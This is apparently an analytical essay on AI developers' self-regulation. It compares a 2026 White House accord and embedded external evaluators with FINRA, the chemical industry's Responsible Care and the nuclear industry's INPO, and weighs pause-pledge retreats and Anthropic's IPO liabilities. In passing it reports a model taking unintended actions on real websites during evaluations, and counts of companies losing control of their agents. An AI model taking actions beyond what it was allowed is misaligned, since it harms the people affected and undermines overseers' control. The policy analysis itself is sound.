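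FINRA is a private organisation with public powers. Firms that deal in securities with the American public generally have to join it. They fund it through fees, and some of them have seats on its board. FINRA writes rules for its members, sends examiners and can demand documents and testimony. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and expulsion would put the firm out of most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

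In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an AI version would make the disputed entry in OpenAI's framework a common rule, and an examiner could decide the question before the launch. A developer that launched against the examiner's decision could lose the right to sell its models.

Mark Thomas had made a similar case in April in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). He cites Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as evidence that competition prevents safety. He borrows from financial regulation the idea that an industry can write binding rules under government oversight. The example is fair, since Anthropic's own explanation was in effect an argument for rules that bind every competitor.

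FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law requires them to belong to it. Congress would have to pass a comparable law for an AI body, or a company could leave as soon as it disliked a ruling. The proposal is therefore closer to co-regulation than to self-regulation, and opponents of legislation can't consistently cite it as an alternative to a statute.

Such a law might still be easier to pass than one creating a conventional regulator. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an academic article, argues that industry self-regulation is the likely future because government has become so weak. Congress is slow and divided. Courts now defer less to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so companies can challenge new rules more easily. Federal policy changes with each president, and the states are producing a patchwork of rules. Industry bodies with a federal backstop could fill some of the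 gap.

The comparison with stockbrokers is weakest on the number of firms. FINRA has thousands of members, so no single firm can dominate it. Perhaps half a dozen American companies can build the most capable models, and they would be writing rules for one another. They might agree on lenient rules, or on strict ones that only large companies could afford to follow. Competitors, including Cohere, have already raised this worry. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares what five big developers have asked for, cites Cohere's objection. Even with many members and a federal supervisor, FINRA has had serious failures. Bernard Madoff, who had served on the board of its predecessor, ran an enormous fraud for years until his sons reported him in 2008.

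### The talks between rivals

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed creating their own standards body. The talks began before Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Both the talks and opposition to the idea were public by mid-September. Gold (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against it.

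Two weeks later, Zuckerberg and the heads of all three companies signed the accord, agreeing to meet regularly about standards. They didn't create a body to write the standards or to check that anyone follows them. The accord seems to go only as far as the least willing signer would accept, although no participant has said so. A pledge that needs every major company's signature will tend to have this problem, but a statute avoids it because Meta can't veto a law.

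Antitrust law is another obstacle. Competitors who agree to release fewer products, or to release them later, may be breaking the law even if their motive is safety, so some people have called for a special waiver. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, thinks companies have more room than that debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes to joint safety work, with different degrees of legal protection and government oversight. Sharing test methods is presumably much safer legally than agreeing not to train larger models until a set date. Fear of antitrust law is therefore a better excuse for not agreeing on a pause than for not agreeing on an audit standard.

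### Evaluators inside the companies

Two signers have since given outsiders inside access without waiting for a standards body. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

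OpenAI followed in mid-November with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The table compares these arrangements with the accord's minimum and with FINRA.

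| | Who chooses the checker | What the checker sees | What the checker may publish | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | Not specified | The board committee must see that the company fixes it |
| FINRA | Federal law obliges firms to join | Firms' records and testimony, on demand | Disciplinary decisions | Fines, suspension or expulsion, with appeal to the SEC |
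| METR at Anthropic | The company | Roughly what an employee sees | Its own reports, with narrow redactions | No announced power beyond publishing |
| OpenAI's assessors | The company | What the agreed scope covers | Their own reports, with redactions and possible delays | No announced power beyond publishing |

This kind of access is a large improvement on what outsiders had before. In a dispute like the one over Deep Think, an evaluator with an employee's access could check the company's records to find out which model was running and when the tests took place. The evaluator could also learn whether staff had objected to how management interpreted a rule.

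The right to publish matters just as much. An auditor who reports only to the board can help a conscientious company find its mistakes, but gives the public no reason to trust a careless one. Since Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, an unfavourable report should come out. OpenAI's assessors are in a weaker position. A delay may be necessary, for example while engineers fix a flaw that a report would reveal to hackers, but a finding delayed until after a launch comes too late to affect the decision. The agreed scope can also keep an assessor from examining the part of the company where the problem is.

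The comparison with bank examiners makes Anthropic's arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank can't refuse or remove the examiners a government agency sends, and the agency can order the bank to change what it does. Anthropic invited METR, and no law would prevent it from ending the invitation after a damaging report. METR must know this, and must also know that other companies are watching how it treats its first host. The friendships Karnofsky described between Anthropic's staff and such nonprofits are another problem.

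Because METR is present in both companies, the same people can compare the companies' practices, which no outsider could do before. But if poor methods cause METR to overlook a danger at one company, it may well miss the same danger at the other.

METR's checks are voluntary and it has no power to punish companies, but a public report could still have legal consequences under California's SB 53. If METR reported that a safeguard described in a company's SB 53 framework didn't exist, the attorney general would have much better evidence than the Midas Project could offer against OpenAI in February.

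### Two months after the signing

The clearest progress since September has been on the third layer, at Anthropic and OpenAI. It does not fully match the accord, which calls for an assessment of whether a company's controls work as intended. An evaluator who studies how models behave may or may not assess that. Anthropic has also tightened a first-layer control. On October 9, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

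The accord probably caused little of this. Anthropic had already begun pilot external reviews under its own policy. OpenAI was under pressure from the break-in, the press and several lawsuits. Its board had had a safety committee since 2024, so the fourth layer may have required little that was new.

The announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI don't cover Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Those four may have appointed auditors and board committees without announcing it, which the accord permits. The 2023 commitments had the same defect. Even a one-page report naming each signer's auditor and board committee members would have made the accord much easier to check.

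Some of the same companies signed another pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, joined it. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents, which the White House accord lacks. But they promised outside testing only "where appropriate", a weaker commitment than the accord's third layer, and they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign.

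## How self-regulation worked in the chemical and nuclear industries

The White House accord is two months old, so nobody can yet measure its effect. The chemical and nuclear industries set up safety programmes after disasters, and researchers have decades of data on both. Chemical companies joined Responsible Care, which let them assess themselves for about 15 years, and its members did no better on pollution than non-members. Nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every American nuclear plant, and their safety record improved greatly.

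### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies hurt careful ones too.

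The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies, which produced most of the industry's output. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes required procedures but not specific results. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but chose its own target, and King and Lenox point out that it could have complied by using less office paper. AI companies have similar freedom when they set their own capability thresholds.

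Each year, the chief executive signed the company's assessment of its own progress, and no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

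### Whether members polluted less

American factories above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used these reports to study 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's total with the total expected for a facility of its size in the same line of business.

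The companies that joined Responsible Care started out dirtier than their peers and didn't catch up. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. In one analysis, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. In a stricter one, which looked only at changes within each company, the difference wasn't significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The study is therefore only weak evidence that Responsible Care did harm, but it found no sign of a benefit. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so the association could have truthfully advertised a large improvement even if its programme had contributed nothing to it.

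This comparison can mislead because companies choose whether to join. If those that join find pollution unusually hard to reduce, an effective programme will look ineffective. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Suppose political pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuades Dow Chemical to join. Its Louisiana plant then also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution, and researchers can compare it with similar plants outside the programme.

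Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership cancelled about four years of cuts. The size of the effect is uncertain. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft that covered fewer plants, they found an increase in only some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the final paper found that members polluted less on average.

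The same two researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction less than a quarter as large, though still worth $180 million a year. One possible explanation for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, so the company has good reason to follow safety advice even if nobody checks, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

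### Why poor performers joined

Suppose that joining a programme costs $1 million a year in dues and paperwork, and halves what a company loses to lawsuits and protests. A clean company that loses $1 million a year would save only $500,000, so it stays out. A dirty one that loses $10 million would save $5 million, so it joins. If nobody inspects the members, the dirty company comes out $4 million ahead without reducing its pollution. If inspectors made it spend $3 million a year on cleaning up, it would still gain $1 million by joining, and its neighbours would benefit from the lower pollution.

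King and Lenox call the programme without inspections a "smoke screen", because membership makes good and bad companies look alike. They add that a member could cite the programme in court as evidence that the company had followed accepted practice. An AI framework could likewise protect a developer that rarely follows it. This could happen even if, as Wildeford expects, other companies' frameworks count against a developer that has none.

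Not every company joined from bad motives. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to join, probably because the industry's poor reputation could hurt them most.

### Outside certification

The obvious remedy was outside inspection. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports an industry representative's response to the criticism: companies had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed third-party certification.

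Third-party certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after certification was introduced, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. These results don't rule out a small benefit, and if members were already having fewer accidents, certification had less room to reduce them.

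The certifiers may also have been wrong to check management systems, because a company can have an excellent system for managing its waste and still produce a lot of it. The audits in the White House accord have the same weakness.

### How INPO inspects a nuclear plant

In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission said the industry should set and police its own standards of excellence, and the government should impose strict standards too. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and within a year every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined.

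Nuclear utilities had an unusually strong reason to cooperate. Electricity can also come from coal or gas, so the country could have closed every reactor after another accident. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives. The standard history of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), echoes that remark in its title. The utilities also depended on one another financially. *Why is INPO far more effective*, an opinion piece by Devanney that favours INPO over the government regulator, notes that a federal law made them in effect the insurers of each other's accidents.

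The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil drilling and described its methods in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). INPO sends about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third come from other utilities for that inspection alone. They spend two weeks at the plant and several more weeks on analysis, and they watch operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO pays industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

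INPO uses its inspectors' findings to grade each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the chief executives privately and shows them every plant's grade. About 40% of plants get a 1, and any executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain it on the spot. One executive called this "management by embarrassment" in an interview with Rees, which *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes at length. The industry's mutual insurer also sees the grades and charges plants with better grades less. It requires its customers to belong to INPO or prove they have equivalent oversight, and no utility had tried the second option when the oil spill commission wrote its report.

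INPO keeps the grades from the public. It used to circulate its written reports throughout the industry, and Rees, who read dozens of them, found the language so tactful that inspectors seemed to be holding back criticism. The chief executives had worried about the risks of putting criticism in writing. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its later head, James Ellis, said discussions became more candid. His account complicates the argument for publishing everything that evaluators find inside AI companies. But secrecy was tolerable at INPO because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, inspected the same plants and INPO told it about serious problems.

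### Peach Bottom and the regulator behind INPO

Embarrassment alone was not enough to make the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania fix its safety problems. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO inspected again, wrote stern letters and met the owner's executives, but the problems continued. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

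The case established INPO's reputation in the industry, and it is a rare example of companies helping to remove a competitor's or neighbour's management over safety. But INPO's pressure alone had failed for years. The NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" (as recounted by King and Lenox), had to order the plant to shut down before it stopped running.

The Union of Concerned Scientists has said that both INPO and the NRC inspected some plants with too little rigour, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

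### Who made the reactors safer

The risk of unplanned shutdowns at nuclear plants fell after the Three Mile Island accident. These shutdowns usually begin with an equipment failure or an operator's mistake and can strain a reactor badly. In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) tracked 47 plants through 5,349 periods of operation. The average period lasted 26 days in 1976–79 and 53 days in 1986–91. After adjusting for factors such as recent maintenance, they found that most of the fall in risk came after 1985 and at the plants that had been worst before the accident.

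INPO's grades should produce that result, since they put the most pressure on the worst plants, but so should the NRC's actions. After the accident, the NRC required more training and better control rooms, and in the late 1980s it kept several plants it considered unsafe closed for years. The two bodies acted at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Researchers also cannot compare INPO members with non-members, as they did for Responsible Care, because every utility joined.

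Taylor and Wolak list other changes that may have helped: mergers that gave plants more experienced operators, and pricing rules that rewarded reliable running. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) offers some evidence that the regulator helped too. He found that a reactor whose operating licence took 10% longer to approve later reported about 4% fewer minor safety incidents, although he warns that the data can't establish cause and effect. INPO probably deserves substantial credit, but nobody has measured what it would have achieved without the NRC.

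### Which conditions AI companies meet

King and Lenox concluded from the two cases that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can judge how a company performs and punish it. King adds in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes also need a place to negotiate new rules. The table compares AI companies, as of early December 2026, with the two older programmes.

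| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Companies graded themselves | Outside teams at every site, every two years | Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, by invitation |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, apparently never used | Poor grades shown to peers, higher insurance costs | None from other companies |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Partial |
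| Regulator in reserve | No agency enforced the codes | The NRC can close a plant | States can fine and sue; bills to block models are before Congress |
| Agreed measures | Public data on emissions | Emergency shutdowns, radiation exposure and others | Almost none |

AI companies come closest to INPO on inspection, since Anthropic gives METR access and OpenAI has embedded assessors. Their half a dozen chief executives can also meet easily, whereas INPO had to win over dozens of utilities. But the accord doesn't tie insurance premiums to audit findings. The proposed AI version of FINRA would supply the missing sanctions.

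Nuclear executives could lend one another inspectors. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), by INPO's former head, explains that other industries struggle to copy this practice because nuclear utilities served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no worries about trade secrets. AI companies compete for the same customers, and their methods are among their most valuable secrets. An engineer from Google could probably find faults in OpenAI's safeguards that METR would miss, but OpenAI would be reluctant to give a competitor's engineer access.

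Competition also weakens AI companies' sense that they share a reputation. A utility in Michigan couldn't win customers from one in Pennsylvania after an accident, but an AI company can hope to win a careless rival's customers, especially if it advertises itself as the safer choice. A large enough disaster would hurt every developer, as Bhopal hurt every chemical company. But the break-in at Hugging Face prompted lawsuits mainly against OpenAI, so other developers had less reason to police the company.

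Competition doesn't always make an industry less safe. After US states opened their electricity markets, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the sales. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in earlier research and found much smaller effects. Still, there is no clear sign that safety declined, as some had feared. A reactor earns nothing during an emergency shutdown, so the owner's interest in profit mostly favours careful operation. A company can keep earning money from an AI model with weak safeguards, and some customers may prefer that model because it refuses fewer requests.

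Taylor and Wolak identify a situation in which nuclear owners would face a temptation more like the one in AI. A reactor that produces 1,000 megawatt-hours an hour, at a running cost of $15 each, makes about $40,000 an hour when the price is $55 per megawatt-hour. The price in Texas reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. The same reactor would make almost $3 million an hour at that price, and an owner with a worrying instrument reading would be much more reluctant to shut it down. Such prices are rare and brief, but an AI company faces similar pressure whenever it has a new model ready and a competitor is about to launch.

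The lack of agreed measures may be the hardest problem to solve. INPO could rank plants because engineers broadly agree that fewer emergency shutdowns and less radiation exposure mean a safer plant. A law required factories to report their emissions, which allowed King and Lenox to show that Responsible Care fell short. They wrote that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they scored AI companies on their White House commitments.

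The best common measure may be how often a company loses control of its agents per million hours of operation. The count that California attributes to OpenAI means little without comparable counts from Anthropic, Google and other companies. Companies would first have to agree on what losing control means. They would also need inspectors to check the counts, because otherwise the company that looked hardest for incidents would appear the most dangerous.

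## Governance or public relations: the arguments weighed

AI companies have almost no agreed measures of safety, so comparisons between them rely largely on expert judgement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, publishes one of the broadest, the AI Safety Index.

### The 2026 grades

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, from bug bounties to the treatment of whistleblowers. They stopped collecting on June 3 and gave the evidence to seven outside experts, who graded the companies in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six area grades.

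| Company | Overall grade and score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have never published safety frameworks, but the reviewers gave each a D- in that category, with some credit for signing other commitments and having safety teams.

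The most important finding for self-regulation is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that publish their model weights. It said that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe. This is a fair objection to some indicators, because a company can hardly stop people from training the safeguards out of a model that anyone can download. But it doesn't explain why Mistral lacks the safety framework it promised at Seoul. If anything, a company that publishes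 weights has more reason to set release rules in advance, because it can't recall a model afterwards.

Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded and runs Encode. Encode's general counsel had publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework four months earlier. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether one severe reviewer lowered a company's average. It concedes that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true.

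These are good reasons to give little weight to the gap between a C+ and a C, especially as OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. They matter much less for the finding about pause pledges, since anyone can check it by comparing the old and new documents. The June cut-off matters more, because the reviewers couldn't take into account OpenAI's decision two months later to halt some of its training of Astra.

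### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, staff and the public while the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

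The signers are an unusual group. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

A long list of eminent signers is evidence of Anthropic's reputation, not of its conduct, and some of them have ties to xAI, a competitor. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded it. The word "quietly" is also unfair, because Anthropic announced the end of its pause commitment and defended the decision at length.

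The signers have a stronger case when they say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself and yet is racing to build it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document Anthropic filed to sell its shares, describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI build better AI. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic can consistently warn about such systems and build them if it thinks someone will build them anyway, but investors are now paying for the development it describes as dangerous.

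Amodei in effect replied at the stock exchange the next day. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. This sounds much like the promise Anthropic dropped in February. But the company's policy contains no such general commitment, and Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

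### Four readings of a retreat

People who agree that four companies weakened their pledges still draw different conclusions from it.

Many critics go further than the evidence when they conclude that self-regulation has failed. The Index's reviewers argued that the credibility of AI safety "can no longer rest on self-governance". One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The four companies did back away from promises to stop, but they didn't abandon the safeguards they had already built. Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its competitors do, and OpenAI still applies extra safeguards to models it rates High.

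Anthropic's leaders draw the narrower conclusion that unilateral promises don't work. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that they made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts this logic but finds it alarming, because the industry's strictest promise disappeared without anyone having to lie. If Kaplan is right, promises that bind every company should last longer, but nobody has been able to test this. By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a slowdown, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on identical terms that each could verify. The Future of Life Institute notes that neither company has said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

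Karnofsky sees honest revision as the way rules improve. If he is right, we would expect companies to tighten some rules and loosen others. OpenAI tightened one in 2025 when it lowered an unrealistically high threshold for cyberattacks. But all four companies loosened their rules on pausing. They may have learned the same lesson or had the same incentive, and the direction of the changes can't show which.

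A related argument is that the old promises were too strict. Anthropic would eventually have needed security that RAND considers impossible at present, and an honest company would drop an impossible rule just as a cynical one would. The old rule, however, only required Anthropic to wait until it could provide that security. The promise was too strict for a company that wanted to keep up with its competitors, but not necessarily for everyone else.

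### How far a retreat should change anyone's mind

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Someone who starts at even odds on whether safety frameworks constrain companies can picture 200 companies, 100 whose frameworks constrain them and 100 whose frameworks are only for show.

If 30 of the constrained companies and 70 of the others later weaken a pledge, 100 companies retreat in total, and 30 of those are constrained. Someone who learns only that a company has retreated should therefore lower their belief from 50% to 30%. Bayes' theorem, the general rule for updating a belief, gives the same answer:

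0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.3

Now suppose half of the constrained companies would also retreat, because first drafts of rules are often bad. Then 120 companies retreat, 50 of them constrained, and belief falls only to about 42%. The table adds a case in which constrained companies are more likely than the others to retreat, and shows the result if four retreats counted as four separate pieces of evidence.

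| Chance of a retreat if frameworks constrain | Chance if they don't | Belief after one retreat | Belief after four independent retreats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 70% | 42% | 21% |
| 50% | 40% | 56% | 71% |

There is an argument for the last row, though it may look perverse. A company needs to rewrite its rules only if it expects to follow them, and it will then put up with bad publicity to do so. Karnofsky's account of the pressure he felt under the old policy fits this argument. The argument was probably stronger in 2023 than it is now, because watchdogs and California's law have since made it riskier to ignore a published rule.

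Using the last column for the four companies in the Index would also be a mistake, because their retreats weren't independent. Once one developer makes its safeguards depend on its rivals, the others have more reason to do the same, so four retreats may provide little more evidence than one.

Evidence on the other side should count too. If a company is twice as likely to add expensive safeguards when its framework constrains it as when it doesn't, seeing the company add them would raise a 30% belief that the framework constrains it back to about 46%. Much of the argument over the weakened pledges is about how likely companies were to weaken them in any case, and people who cite the retreat as proof rarely state their assumptions about that likelihood.

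### What lasts after the announcement

The best argument that frameworks are a form of governance is that they create work which continues after the publicity ends. Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's monitors, for example, need staff for as long as the products are on sale. Anthropic also last updated the summary on its voluntary commitments web page in July 2026, three years after its first promises to the White House. By then, hardly anyone was asking about them. The page proves little about the quality of the work, but a company interested only in good press would probably have stopped maintaining it.

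Reputation gives companies another reason to keep their word, though the penalty for breaking it seems to vary widely by audience. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion the day after the signers called it unsafe, so investors were evidently not deterred. Its researchers may care more. When Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed his comments, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Because companies compete hard for researchers, management may worry more about a few resignations than about a long list of signatures.

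But a reputation for caution can also cost a company money. Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. In its IPO filing, the company warns investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A company that only wanted good publicity would find a vaguer position easier.

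Frameworks have also served as templates for law, most directly in California's SB 53. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. This influence is a real achievement for voluntary documents, but laws modeled on them can also inherit their gaps.

### When a false promise becomes a legal risk

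A voluntary promise can have legal effects once customers or investors rely on it. Federal law forbids companies to mislead consumers about things that matter to their choices, and the Federal Trade Commission doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead them. States have similar laws, and California is using its own against OpenAI.

Like SB 53's ban on misleading statements, these laws work much better against false claims about the present than against sincere promises that a company later drops. Courts also tend to dismiss general assurances, such as "safety is our highest priority", as salesmanship that no reasonable person would rely on. Companies therefore face the most legal risk from specific statements, which are also the most useful to outsiders.

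Securities law gives investors similar protection, and Anthropic's listing has made it much more important. Anyone who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration documents, without showing that Anthropic intended to mislead. The damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offer price because of the misstatement. On an offering of $81.3 billion, a 10% fall could mean damages of about $8 billion, roughly 8,000 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. For statements Anthropic makes elsewhere, such as in a Risk Report, investors would have to prove that it knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

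Investors have recovered money over a company's safety claims before. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Shareholders sued, alleging that Massey had misled them about its safety record, and Massey's new owner settled for $265 million.

Liability affects what companies are willing to write. The State of AI, a commentary published before the listing, argued that if Anthropic described the danger as its own staff do, it would give plaintiffs' lawyers a damaging document, but if it played the danger down, it could mislead investors. Anthropic chose to include the warnings, which run to more than 90 pages, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes one about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz still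 thinks that the filing downplays both the danger and what Anthropic would give up for safety.

Such warnings also protect the company that writes them. Anthropic told investors that it could not assure them that its safeguards would be adequate, so an investor will find it hard to complain merely because one fails. Securities law would even allow a company to announce that it will release a dangerous model whenever a rival does, as long as the statement was true.

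Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The people with the most to lose from a catastrophe may own no shares. Anthropic could reply that its Risk Reports already serve this purpose. But investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, whereas a member of the public who reads a misleading Risk Report would usually have to rely on a state official to act.

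The listing also gives Anthropic's staff a new financial reason to avoid safety delays. Its 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, so they would lose $11.6 billion if a two-month delay reduced the share price by 5%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the seven directors, should help to resist that pressure. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" in a dispute over safety. All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve the trust. Amodei argues that the listing strengthens Anthropic's finances and therefore its resolve. More cash does make a delay easier to survive, but the people deciding on one can now see each day how much it reduces their wealth.

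### Rules that companies write and judge for themselves

Those who see frameworks as public relations point out that the same company writes the rule, runs the test and interprets the result. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and related technologies against six standards from political theory. Voluntary commitments did worst, failing four of the standards.

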